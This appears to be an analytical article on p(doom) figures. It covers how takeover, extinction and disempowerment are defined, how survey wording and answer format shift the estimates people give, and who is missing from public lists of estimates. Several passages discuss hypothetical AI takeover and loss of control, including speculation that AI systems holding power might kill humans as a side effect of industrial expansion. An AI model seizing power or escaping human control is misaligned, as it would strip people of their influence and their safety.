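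| AI systems seize power, and people live on in comfort | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends |
| People slowly lose their influence, though no one chose this | No | No | Depends | Yes | Depends |
| A brutal dictatorship uses AI to stay in power forever | No | No | No | Depends | Yes |
| People freely choose a successor species, which flourishes | Depends | No | Depends | Depends | No |

People disagree about how bad it would be to live comfortably under AI rule. Kulveit and colleagues think losing the ability to direct resources would be an enormous loss of potential even if living standards never fell. Christiano writes that an AI takeover may not be an objectively terrible future, though he expects it to be pretty bad on average.

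How to classify the slow loss of influence depends largely on whether people can still switch the AI systems off. They might have the power to do so but find the consequences unacceptable. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes a "passive" loss of control, in which people delegate important decisions because of competition or trust. This would cover such a case. The loss is an existential catastrophe only if it is permanent and makes the future much worse.

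If a dictator's AI systems obey him, there is no takeover or loss of control. Whether humanity has lost its influence depends on whether one man's influence counts as humanity's. Ord would call this an "enforced dystopia", described on an EA Forum page as a dystopia that only some of the people living in it want.

In the case of the successor species, it is unclear whether a voluntary ending counts as extinction. Greenblatt excludes cases where people make an informed decision to die out or to turn themselves into something very different. But a freely chosen future can still be bad, and Ord also has a category for "desired dystopias", which most of their inhabitants want even though they contain little of value. If the chosen successors turned out to have no conscious experiences, the last "No" in the table might have to change to "Yes".

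Some of the outcomes contain others. Every takeover involves a loss of control and disempowerment, because people who could still stop the AI systems would not have lost decisive power. Being wiped out also implies disempowerment, since the dead have no influence. If "extinction" leaves out endings that people freely choose, as it does for Greenblatt, then for anyone with consistent beliefs:

P(takeover) ≤ P(loss of control)

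P(takeover) ≤ P(disempowerment)

P(extinction) ≤ P(disempowerment)

P(extinction) ≤ P(existential catastrophe)

Someone who counts a freely chosen successor species as extinction could break the last two rules without contradicting themselves. The other pairs only overlap, so a person could give extinction a higher or lower probability than takeover without making a mistake.

Suppose someone gives each of the five futures a 5% chance and thinks nothing else can go wrong. Their probability of takeover is 5%. Depending on how they settle the unclear cases, their probability of extinction is 5–10%, of loss of control 5–15%, of existential catastrophe 10–20% and of disempowerment 15–25%. They could therefore state a p(doom) of 5% or 25% with the same beliefs.

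### Christiano's several numbers

Christiano published his figures after people misinterpreted numbers he had given on a podcast. He used "powerful AI" to mean AI powerful enough to make human labor obsolete.

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% |
| ...by AI systems that humans build | 15% |
| ...by smarter systems that those AI systems build later | 7% |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% |
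| ...because of a takeover | 11% |
| ...for other reasons, such as a more destructive war | 9% |
| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% |

The 46% covers both of the other outcomes, but adding 22% and 20% would count the deaths from takeover twice. Subtracting them once gives the chance of a takeover, mass death or both. Christiano then adds 15% for other ways to ruin the future, such as "driving ourselves crazy", creating a permanent dystopia or making unwise commitments:

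22% + 20% − 11% + 15% = 46%

Only 20 of these 46 percentage points cover outcomes in which most people die within the ten years. The other 26 cover outcomes in which most people survive the decade but suffer an irreversible loss.

A popular online list of p(doom) figures wrongly notes that Christiano gives about 20% for human extinction. His 20% is for "most humans" dying, which he confirmed in the comments meant more than half. The mistake is understandable, because in his working for the 46% he labeled the 9% as "additional extinction probability". When a reader asked about this, he said he had been imprecise and had assumed the two probabilities were very similar. Since extinction is one way for most people to die, 20% is an upper limit on his probability of extinction within those ten years.

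The same list gives Christiano's overall p(doom) as 50%, while Astral Codex Ten's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)*, from March 2023, gives 10–20%. The lower range probably refers to something like takeover, and the higher figure to something like his 46%. Anyone who assumed that both measured the same thing might think he had become far more worried that spring.

Even the 46% doesn't quite fit p(doom), which is supposed to cover catastrophes that AI causes. Christiano thought there was a good chance that AI would speed up change and that something else would then kill us, which he wouldn't describe as dying "from AI". He also warned that he might give an estimate of 50% one day and 33% or 66% on another, usually without having learned anything new.

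### From takeover to extinction

In a forum discussion in 2026, someone asked Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research for the probability of human extinction in the next ten years. He replied with a probability of takeover, about 35%, and said he mostly agreed with Greenblatt about what would happen next. Greenblatt's guess is that a takeover has a 25% chance of leading to extinction. Multiplying the two gives:

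P(takeover within ten years, then extinction) = 0.35 × 0.25 ≈ 9%

A list that recorded Shlegeris's 35% as his answer to the original question would overstate his forecast of extinction about fourfold. But 9% isn't quite the right answer either, because Greenblatt's 25% covers the 300 years after a takeover. He explained in the discussion that he imagined most deaths within a few years, but that full extinction might take considerably longer. So the chance of extinction within the ten years should be lower than 9%, unless extinction without a takeover makes up the difference. The 9% also leaves out voluntary extinction and any takeover after the first ten years.

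Greenblatt's definition of death also includes an unusual case. If AI systems scanned someone's brain and ran it on a computer without their consent, he would count that person as dead unless they turned out to be fine with it on reflection. He would not count uploads that people agreed to.

He also expects a takeover to kill about half of the people alive at the time, on average. By the same multiplication, the average person's chance of dying in a takeover that begins within ten years is about 18%, twice the 9% chance of extinction. People who care mainly about their own families may find the 18% more relevant.

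The 25% is a rough guess. Greenblatt thinks that AI systems with all the power and no reason to keep people alive would kill everyone, probably as a side effect of industrial growth, for example by boiling the oceans. But even a slight concern for humans might be enough for them to spare humanity, because he estimates that doing so would probably slow their expansion by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. He puts the chance of extinction from industrial growth at 15%, from AI systems that want to harm people at 4%, and from the violence of the takeover itself at about 5%.

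A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* objected that a billionth of those resources could still be an entire galaxy, so an AI system that slightly prefers a living Earth to a dead one might still prefer an extra galaxy to a living Earth. Greenblatt replied that by slight concern he meant enough to give up the galaxy. This answers the objection, but it requires AI systems to care more, and nobody knows how likely they are to care that much.

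Another commenter, on Redwood Research's blog, put the chance that AI systems would care even a little about keeping people around at no more than 10–15%. If Greenblatt is right that indifferent AI systems would kill everyone, extinction would be at least 85% likely after a takeover. Shlegeris's 35% chance of takeover would then imply about a 30% chance of extinction, instead of the 9% implied by Greenblatt's 25%. Using Greenblatt's figure is safe here only because Shlegeris said he mostly shared Greenblatt's view. Applying it to a stranger's probability of takeover would attribute to them an opinion they may strongly reject.

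### A survey that joined two outcomes

In February 2026, the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small event for leaders in the field, asked attendees: "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" The 59 people who agreed to share their answers gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%. Nine people said 70% or more.

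The question has a clear deadline but doesn't mention AI, so an asteroid strike would count. One respondent wrote that most of their probability came from the effects of technological progress more generally, such as nuclear war after civilization collapses. The answers are therefore not quite p(doom) figures, although AI presumably accounts for most of the risk these respondents had in mind.

Because the question joins extinction and a second outcome with "or", an answer of 25% doesn't show how much of that probability is for extinction. Some large surveys of AI researchers combine the same two outcomes. In this survey, respondents' comments show that they also disagreed about what the second outcome was.

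One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they said might not make the future bad. Another counted only futures in which humanity has lost control and "few to none of our values are preserved". That respondent did not count a future in which people deliberately empower a successor species that keeps many of our values, even if AI systems are "calling the shots". A third would not call a future disempowerment if people's considered preferences still had a major influence on it, even if humans as they exist today were gone. A fourth wondered how much control most of us have over our own time even now.

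Suppose a survey asks for the probability of extinction or disempowerment. Two respondents, Maya and Tom, both see an 8% chance of extinction and a 30% chance that AI systems take charge but preserve most human values. Maya counts the second outcome as disempowerment because people no longer make the decisions, so she answers 38%. Tom does not, because most human values survive, so he answers 8%. The survey would record a 30-point difference even though their forecasts are the same.

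Permanent dictatorship is another unclear case. Since a dictator is human, some respondents may have left it out of their 25% and others may have included it. When the organizers asked where the field should direct more resources, the most popular answer was AI-enabled takeover by humans, such as a permanent authoritarian state. Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted more or much more work on it.

A commenter also complained that the organizers had invited people partly because they agreed with one cluster of ideas, asked them to read memos by some of its central members, polled them, and then presented the results as the views of the field's leaders. The commenter guessed that this cluster represents about 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. One of the organizers agreed that the effect was real but thought it was smaller than the commenter suggested, because many attendees had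 probably answered before they read the memos or saw the full agenda. The write-up includes the caveat that the sample probably leans toward people who already take the risks seriously.

Another commenter named five groups outside the cluster, including Yudkowsky's research institute, PauseAI, academic machine-learning researchers and people around Anthropic. An attendee replied that about two and a half of the five had been decently represented. More guests from PauseAI would probably have raised the median, and more academics lowered it. The complaint is therefore a reason to distrust the 25% as a summary of the field, but it doesn't show whether the figure is too high or too low.

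## What fixed-wording surveys show about question and answer format

A fixed-wording survey lets readers see which words each person was responding to. The organizers can also test the effect of wording by giving different versions of the question to groups chosen at random. Two random groups of several hundred people should have similar beliefs on average, so if their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the cause must be the wording.

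### The Expert Survey on Progress in AI

The research project AI Impacts, which Katja Grace leads, has run the Expert Survey on Progress in AI four times. It contacts researchers who have recently published in leading AI conferences and journals, and received responses from 352 in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. AI Impacts published the 2024 results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

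*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) reports that over half of the 2024 respondents saw at least a 10% chance of AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and that 72% wanted society to give AI safety research more priority. Most respondents were academics with no company affiliation, which Alexander uses as evidence that the fear is not a marketing ploy by AI companies.

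*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the larger 2023 round. Each respondent received one of three versions of the question about extinction or disempowerment. The versions differed in the cause they named and in whether they set a deadline.

| Version | Cause and period | Respondents | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | "future AI advances" | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
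| Control | "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| 100-year | "future AI advances", "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 41% |

Respondents disagreed widely, which the medians don't show. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that the middle 90% of answers to the broad version ran from 0% to 70%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), which adapted the broad version for an audience at Harvard, gives the mean as 16.2%. This is more than three times the median because a minority of high answers pulled it up.

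### A part more likely than the whole

Losing control of AI systems is one way AI advances could cause a catastrophe, so the outcome in the control version can't be more likely than the outcome in the broad version. Yet the median answer to the control version was twice as high.

Each respondent saw only one version, so none contradicted themselves. If Priya gave 10% to the control version and Lukas gave 5% to the broad one, they may just disagree about AI. Priya might have given 15% to the broad version, and Lukas 3% to the control version. But individual disagreement can't explain a gap between large random groups, since each group should contain about the same share of people like Priya. If everyone would have answered both versions consistently, the median for the broad version should have been at least as high as the median for the control version, apart from chance.

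Chance may well have played a part, because the medians exaggerate the difference between the two groups. At least half of the people who saw the broad version answered 5% or less, and 47% answered 10% or more, so at most about 3% gave an answer in between. People tend to choose round numbers, so a few more people in every hundred answering 10% is enough to move the median from 5% to 10%. The share answering 10% or more differed only slightly between the versions, at 47% and 51%. Even if the wording had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least that large about one time in ten.

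(Grace and colleagues describe these people in one place as giving "at least" 10% and in another as giving more than 10%. It has to be "at least", because the median for the control version could not be 10% if 51% of the answers were higher.)

However, the medians in 2022 were also 5% for the broad version and 10% for the control version. The groups were small that year, with 149 and 162 people, so the result would be weak evidence on its own, but luck is a less convincing explanation for a difference that appeared in both rounds.

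If the wording is responsible, one possible reason is that people find a specific cause easier to imagine than a general one. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people how many seven-letter words ending in "ing" they would expect to find in four pages of a novel, and asked others about seven-letter words with "n" as the sixth letter. People gave much higher estimates for "ing", although every such word also has "n" in sixth place. Similarly, "inability to control" suggests how a disaster would start, while "future AI advances" brings no particular disaster to mind.

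Some respondents may also have read the control version as a request for a conditional estimate. The question could mean "How likely is it that we lose control of AI and this destroys us?" or "If we can't control AI, how likely is it that this destroys us?" Someone who sees a 20% chance of losing control, and a 40% chance of catastrophe if that happens, would answer 8% under the first reading and 40% under the second. The broad version hardly has this problem, because almost everyone expects AI to advance. AI Impacts tested its questions on people who thought aloud as they answered, which should have caught some misreadings but probably not all.

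The share of respondents giving at least 10% fell from 47% to 41% when the question covered only the next 100 years. A drop is logical, because the risk within a century can't exceed the risk over all time. A commenter on *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition* found it far-fetched, though logically possible, that much of the risk lies more than a century away. Alternatively, a deadline may make people think about timing, which they might otherwise ignore.

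The meaning of the 2024 result depends on which version it refers to, and Alexander doesn't say. If over half of respondents gave at least 10%, the median must also be at least 10%. If the figure is for the broad version, the median has at least doubled since 2023, though the share giving at least 10% may have risen by only a few percentage points. If it is for the control version, 51% had already given at least 10% in 2023, and researchers may be no more worried than before.

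### Five boxes instead of one

Nearly all the 2023 respondents also answered a question in a different format. Grace and colleagues told them to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" (machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers) will exist at some point. Respondents then divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

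The median for "extremely bad" was 5%, the same as for the broad version. But the mean was 9%, compared with 16.2% for the broad version, and 38% of people gave at least 10%, compared with 47%. This is odd, because "extremely bad" seems to cover at least as much as extinction and permanent disempowerment, and assuming that such powerful machines exist should, if anything, raise the risk. The groups overlapped heavily, so a difference in who answered probably doesn't explain the gap.

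The boxes may have lowered the highest answers. A person who sees a single question about extinction can type 50% without thinking about other outcomes. With five boxes, the same person has to divide the remaining 50% among the other four, and may decide that 50% is too little for them.

The difference could also reflect values. One commenter on *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition* suggested that some people might think severe disempowerment would be good. Others may consider it bad but not extremely bad. Either group could give 20% to the broad version and 5% to the "extremely bad" box without contradicting themselves. The survey can't separate these explanations, because its organizers changed the format and the outcome at the same time.

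Answers in the "extremely bad" box also show that a median can stay the same while the distribution changes. The median was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, but from 2022 to 2023 the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents giving at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%.

Wording had an even larger effect on forecasts of timing. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents in how many years high-level machine intelligence would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely, and asked others how likely it was within fixed periods, such as 10, 20 and 50 years. The 50% point was 17 years away for respondents who gave years and 34 for those who gave probabilities.

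When the answers from both formats are combined, respondents expected a 50% chance of machines that could do every *task* by 2047, but of machines that could do every *occupation* only by 2116. An occupation is largely a collection of tasks, so the dates should be close, and Grace and colleagues don't know why they aren't. Only the question about tasks came with an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption, and respondents considered specific jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, before answering the question about occupations. Anyone who expects the danger to arrive with such machines could give a very different p(doom) for 2100 depending on which date they had in mind.

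### Who answered

In January 2024, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) released the 2023 results in an early version of the same paper. Headline writers reported that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity, leaving out the words about disempowerment. Grace has since acknowledged that nobody can tell how much of the 5% is for literal extinction, and that some evidence suggests the share is low. Some respondents wrote in comments that they had other outcomes in mind.

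Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported criticism of the survey's framing and of its connections to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good and has long treated AI as a major risk. If people who share the organizers' concerns are more likely to take part, the results will overstate how worried researchers are.

Grace answers such objections in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. About 15% of the roughly 20,000 researchers she contacted took part, compared with 4% in a similar survey by another team. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. Even if those who dropped out were the least worried, the medians would still be 5%.

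It is harder to know what the other 85% think, since they never started the survey, but Grace offers indirect evidence. Only about 10% of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, so committed safety researchers can't have been a large share. People who had thought about the topic only "a little" or "very little" gave a median of 5%, the same as everyone else.

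This is good evidence that enthusiasts didn't create the headline figure, but weaker evidence that the two groups hold the same views. Because 5% is a popular round number, the groups' medians could match even if their views differ. The median for "extremely bad" outcomes, for example, stayed at 5% while the mean fell by a third.

The biases that AI Impacts could measure point in both directions. Women took part at about two thirds of the overall rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were also less likely to take part, but gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment. In 2024, AI Impacts asked people who declined to take part for their reasons. Only 12 people out of tens of thousands replied, too few to support a conclusion, and two of them mentioned consequences they feared from such research, including support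 for slowing AI down.

Grace argues that money for this work has been easy to find, so the organizers have little reason to please donors. Much of it went on paying respondents $50 each, and she thinks it would be strange to spend about $100,000 on reducing bias and then introduce some for the donors' sake. That seems reasonable, but it addresses only motives. Critics of the framing don't need to believe that anyone was dishonest, because well-meaning organizers can still choose questions that make one kind of future easier to imagine.

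### Percentages and odds

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters and specialists estimated several risks to humanity and tried to persuade one another. Grace and colleagues list both groups' median estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100.

| Group | Median | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10–0.75% |
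| Experts on nuclear and biological risks | 2% | 1.00–4.03% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49–10.00% |
| Experts on existential risk in general | 4.75% | 1.9–14.0% |

The general experts' median is more than 12 times the superforecasters'. Everyone estimated the same outcome by the same date, so differing definitions are much less likely to explain the gap here than in a list of informal estimates. But there were only 15 general experts, compared with 88 superforecasters, and the experts' interval is wide. People who already fear extinction are also more likely to make a career of studying it.

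The tournament's organizers also ran an experiment on members of the public, which suggests that the way people enter a probability can matter far more than who they are. Some respondents gave a percentage. Others first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". According to AI Impacts, the "1 in X" group gave probabilities of extinction nearly six orders of magnitude lower, which is roughly the difference between 5% and 1 in 20 million.

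People asked for a percentage tend to think in whole numbers from 0 to 100. Someone who feels that extinction is very unlikely but possible may write 1%, the smallest whole number above zero, although 1% is a thousand times higher than 1 in 100,000. People asked for odds can write "1 in a million" as easily as "1 in a hundred". Superforecasters have more practice with small probabilities, which may be why their median was 0.38% instead of a round number.

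The odds format isn't neutral either, because its examples of rare events may have suggested that extinction was rare too. The odds group both saw these examples and answered in odds, so comparing it with the percentage group can't show which of the two changes mattered. PauseAI's ranking, which puts p(doom) figures next to the risk of Russian roulette, might push answers higher.

Grace doubts that the AI researchers who said 5% meant something tiny. Someone who believed 0.0001% and wanted to enter a whole number would choose 0% or 1%. Many researchers gave 10% or more, and it would be strange if they had all made the same mistake. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave probabilities similar to or slightly higher than the others', whereas more thought should have lowered their answers if the figures were just careless. Grace also notes that the tournament's result is extreme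 and that, as far as she knows, nobody has repeated it.

These are good reasons not to divide the researchers' answers by a million. But the argument about 0% and 1% works only if people already have a definite probability in mind. Many may only feel that extinction is unlikely, in which case the number they give depends partly on the format. They may answer 5% when asked for a percentage and 1 in a million when asked for odds, because both sound unlikely to them.

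### When 50% means "I don't know"

Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999), in *Fifty–Fifty = 50%?*, argued that some people who answer 50% are using "fifty-fifty" in its everyday sense of having no idea, rather than judging the event as likely as not. One sign of this is a spike at 50%, with far fewer answers at 40% or 60%.

People who answer 50% because they have no opinion can badly distort the mean. Suppose 90 of 100 respondents believe the risk is 5%, and the other 10 have no opinion and write 50%. The mean is 9.5%, nearly twice what anyone with an opinion believes, while the median stays at 5%. Such answers could explain some of the gap between the researchers' mean of 16.2% and their median of 5%, though some researchers do believe the risk is high.

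An answer of 50% can also be a considered judgment. Irving, for example, explained that his 50% reflected several unresolved debates about superintelligence. Researchers and podcast hosts can check by asking anyone who answers 50% whether they think the chances are equal or are just unsure.

### An audience at Harvard

On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares presented the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* at Harvard and took questions from Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there. They surveyed the audience before and after the event. About 180 people came, and 89 completed both surveys.

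Kestin and Soares used the wording of AI Impacts' broad version but told people to "assume that companies developing AI technology proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". Respondents chose one of seven bins (under 5%, 5–20%, 20–40%, 40–60%, 60–80%, 80–95% or above 95%) instead of typing a number. Each bin had a description, such as "roughly a coin flip" for 40–60%. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40–60% bin, compared with 5% for the AI researchers in 2023.

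To explain the gap, Kestin and Soares point to the audience's decision to attend, other differences between the two groups, the "unimpeded" clause, the bins, and more than two years of progress in AI.

The clause makes the estimate conditional, which would change some people's answers a lot. Ruth, the imaginary respondent who put the overall risk at 74% but expected a halt to save almost everyone, would have to answer 92%. Daniel, who thought a halt would hardly help, would barely change his answer.

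The bins can explain some of the gap, but probably not most of it. Kestin and Soares calculated averages by counting each answer as the midpoint of its bin. A researcher who would have typed 5% belongs in the 5–20% bin, which counts as 12.5%. Binning could therefore raise a median of 5% to 12.5%, but not to 50%.

The layout of the bins might have a larger effect. Five of the seven bins were for answers of 20% or more, which may have made high answers look normal. The "coin flip" bin was in the middle, so people with no idea could easily choose it. Before the event, only 17% of respondents were very or completely confident in their estimates.

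The audience was unusual. Kestin and Soares also asked whether people agreed with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and 93% agreed before the event. Using the same wording, pollsters found 70% agreement among US voters in 2023, and a student-run survey found about 40% among Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Opinions may have shifted between the surveys, but people who attend a talk about human extinction are probably more worried than most.

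The Harvard survey differed from AI Impacts' in so many ways that nobody can say how much each difference affected the results. Kestin and Soares could have measured the effect of "unimpeded" by leaving it out for a random half of the audience. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* describes a closer comparison, in which researchers put AI Impacts' broad question to 241 language models, but the format still differed because the models also had to give a 90% interval and a short explanation.

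After the event, the mean answer at Harvard rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of respondents didn't change their answer. The median moved up to the 60–80% bin, which makes the change look like 20 points. About an hour of argument and discussion moved the mean by roughly the difference between answers to the one-box and five-box questions in AI Impacts' survey.

People who knew little about the subject changed their answers most. Of the 15 who said they had heard "a little" about it before, nine gave a higher answer afterwards and none gave a lower one. Of the ten self-described experts, none gave a higher answer and two gave a lower one. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that some people may have felt social pressure to give higher answers after the talk, although the survey was anonymous. Since they were the event's speaker and moderator, it would be useful for somebody else to repeat the survey.

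### Polls that ask for words

Pollsters often ask the public about AI risk without asking for a numerical probability. For a Yahoo News poll in October 2025, YouGov had 1,770 adults in the US rate the likelihood of AI destroying humanity. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 53% chose "somewhat" or "very" likely, and that 63% gave one of those answers when asked about AI becoming too advanced for humans to control.

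"Somewhat likely" has no fixed meaning, and a person who sees a 15% chance of extinction may choose it because "unlikely" sounds too reassuring. The 53% figure therefore doesn't show that 53% of Americans have a p(doom) above 50%. It also can't be converted into the Harvard survey's result, or the reverse, because the Harvard survey attached numbers to its labels, and anyone who wanted to say that the catastrophe was more likely than not had to choose at least 60–80%.

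Answers to questions about optimism are also hard to convert into a probability of catastrophe. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 216 computer science professors, in which 72% were somewhat or extremely optimistic about where "we will land with AI in the end". That result is compatible with AI Impacts' own survey, in which 68% of researchers thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes.

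In a 2022 survey of researchers who had published at computational linguistics conferences, 36% agreed it was "plausible" that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Two people who both put the chance at 2% could answer differently if only one of them considers 2% enough to make something plausible. The 36% therefore depends partly on how respondents use the word.

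The Center for AI Safety's statement doesn't include a probability. People who think extinction is very unlikely can still want governments to make preventing it a priority because so much is at stake, while others who think it is likely can disagree because they believe governments would only make things worse. The 70% of US voters who agreed with the statement in 2023 were supporting a policy, so their answers are weak evidence of how likely they thought extinction was.

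In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, 35% of the researchers who answered a similar question from AI Impacts preferred slower progress. The difference may partly reflect the wording of the questions, because AI Impacts asked which speed over the next five years would make respondents feel most optimistic about humanity's future, and offered no option to stop.

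## How informal estimates are collected, and whose are missing

Survey organizers choose whom to ask before they know the answers, whereas collectors of informal estimates start with numbers already stated in public. Lists of informal estimates therefore leave out anyone who has not stated a number publicly or whose statement no collector noticed.

### The lists

Wikipedia's list of P(doom) estimates is probably the best known. On December 5, 2026, it included 39 people, from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen at 0% to the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, whose highest figure was 99.999999%. A volunteer editor finds a statement in an article, interview or post and adds a row with the person's name, occupation and figure, a reference and usually a date. Anyone can correct the row, and other editors can delete it if they think the source is weak or the person isn't notable enough. Wikipedia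 discourages people from editing pages about themselves, so anyone who thinks their figure is wrong is expected to ask another editor to change it.

The table has no column for the outcome, the period or the condition. Editors can explain these in a footnote, but only 13 of the 39 rows have an explanatory footnote, and eight of those cover at least one of the three. A row doesn't need a specific percentage either. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind are both listed as ">0%", with the footnotes "Big enough to take seriously" and "Worth researching really carefully".

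PauseAI chooses the entries for its list of P(doom) estimates and links each figure to its source. A copy from May 2026 has 22 named people and four groups, plus five other dangers for comparison, such as a gunshot wound to the chest. PauseAI campaigns to pause AI and invites readers to join at the bottom of the list, so it has an obvious reason to favor alarming figures. But the list also includes the superforecasters' low estimate and Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer who considers doom less likely than an asteroid strike.

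Of the 22 people on PauseAI's list, 18 are also in Wikipedia's table. PauseAI's list seems to have prompted at least one of Wikipedia's entries: Yampolskiy gave his 99.999999% in a March 2024 post that linked to the list, and Wikipedia's editors now cite that post. When the same figure appears in both places, it probably comes from a single statement.

William Leiss and Richard Smith made the Simon Fraser University chart, *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position*, to accompany a book. They took the estimates from interviews, surveys, social media and other public statements, and sorted people into four groups according to their reasoning:

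- external control of AI is enough
- the problem is serious but solvable with effort
- external control is inadequate
- alignment is unsolvable

*About the Book*, a page on the project's website, describes external control as monitoring and constraining AI systems from outside, rather than building good values into them. The grouping can separate two people who both say 20% for different reasons. But it takes more judgment than recording a percentage, and Leiss and Smith have little to go on when a podcast guest gives a number without explaining it.

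Leiss and Smith also mark people who have a conflict of interest. They describe the mark as an observation about "professional constraints", not an accusation of dishonesty. The chart gives two definitions of a conflict. The legend covers anyone who "builds or funds the systems in question", while the note below covers people who lead or co-founded companies that build frontier AI. Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic but not the company, would have a conflict under the first definition but not the second. Neither definition covers a researcher paid by donors who worry about AI, or an author selling a book about extinction.

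Michael Aird of Convergence Analysis started a database of existential risk estimates in 2020 because he thought people were relying on too few of them. He kept seeing the results of an informal 2008 survey of risk researchers, which apparently had only 13 participants, and suspected that such figures had influenced major decisions, including his own choice of career. He collected every quantitative estimate he could find, made a separate sheet for conditional estimates, and invited readers to suggest additions and corrections. When one reader sent in a gloomy prediction by the physicist Frank Tipler that gave no probability, Aird added the quotation but left the estimate column blank. AI Impacts' *Quantitative Estimates of AI Risk* draws heavily on Aird's database, so anyone he missed could easily be missing there too.

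Globaia's *How It Could Go*, a web page with a chart of estimates, has the strictest rules. Globaia removed any figure it could not trace to the person's own words. The shape of each marker shows whether the person was talking about everyone dying, humanity's end or permanent subjugation, loss of control, or things going very badly. People who have discussed the danger without giving a number appear in a separate band, next to their words. Altman's "Big enough to take seriously" would fit better there than in a column of percentages.

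### Podcasts, interviews and posts

In April 2026, the maker of a podcast search tool used it to search 392 episodes of shows such as 80,000 Hours and AXRP for "p(doom)" and related terms, then posted a summary with estimates from about 10% to 99%. Readers could trace the results to dated episodes. One result needed checking, because the summary attributed to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, a 10% estimate that his interviewer, Lex Fridman, had apparently given as his own.

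Commenters objected that people who appear on AI safety podcasts, or who use the term p(doom) at all, are more worried than most. The tool's maker agreed. Skeptics such as LeCun and Andrew Ng, a prominent machine-learning researcher, rarely go on these shows, and when they do, they tend to dispute the premise instead of giving a number.

Liron Shapira avoids part of this problem on *Doom Debates* by asking every guest for a number and inviting people who disagree with him. By his count, more than a third of his guests either give a figure outside 10–90% or get stuck on whether the question makes sense. One debate was between the physicist Max Tegmark, at over 90%, and the policy writer Dean Ball, at under 0.1%. Wikipedia's table includes Tegmark but not Ball. At least four of its 39 rows cite interviews by Shapira, so his choice of guests affects the table too.

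Unlike a survey organizer, Shapira argues with the people he questions. When Liam Robins, who later reached 17.42%, was a guest, his estimate rose from about 3% to 8% during the conversation, according to Shapira's outline of the episode. Robins may have heard good arguments, but an editor who adds him to a list has to choose between the 3% and 8% figures, and Shapira helped to form the later one.

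Doom or Bloom's *How will AI change our future?* maps more than 40 public figures between "doom" and "bloom" and invites visitors to add themselves. More than 30 of them have no row in Wikipedia's table, including Ng, the economist Daron Acemoglu, and the AI critics Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru. The site is useful for finding missing people, but a position on its map is not a p(doom). The page lists people in an order that starts with Yudkowsky and ends near Andreessen, with Bender and Gebru soon after Hinton. If that order follows the map, "doom" there includes expecting any kind of harm from AI. Before using a position as data, a researcher would need to know who assigned it, from which statements, and whether the person placed there had agreed to it.

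Nobody seems to have systematically collected the posts that AI company staff wrote after Coxon resigned. The closest substitute is Zeteo's article of September 10, but its journalists picked nine insiders who were sounding the alarm, which would have excluded any employee who thought the alarm was overblown. The article is evidence that some staff are frightened, but it can't be used to estimate what share are.

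### Six places to drop out

A person's estimate must pass through six stages before it can appear on a list, starting with forming a view and putting a number on it. Different people drop out at each stage.

| Stage | Who tends to drop out | Probable effect on the listed figures |
|---|---|---|
| Having a view | People who find the question silly or dull | Higher |
| Thinking in probabilities | People outside rationalist and forecasting circles | Probably higher |
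| Being asked | People whom AI podcasts don't invite | Higher |
| Answering in public | Cautious employees, and skeptics who reject the question | Unknown |
| Being noticed | People with unremarkable answers | More extreme, and probably higher |
| Being judged notable | Nearly all working researchers | Unknown |

The second stage probably raises the figures because rationalists like using probabilities and also took up AI risk early. Using probabilities doesn't itself make people pessimistic, since superforecasters use them constantly and their median estimate for extinction was 0.38%.

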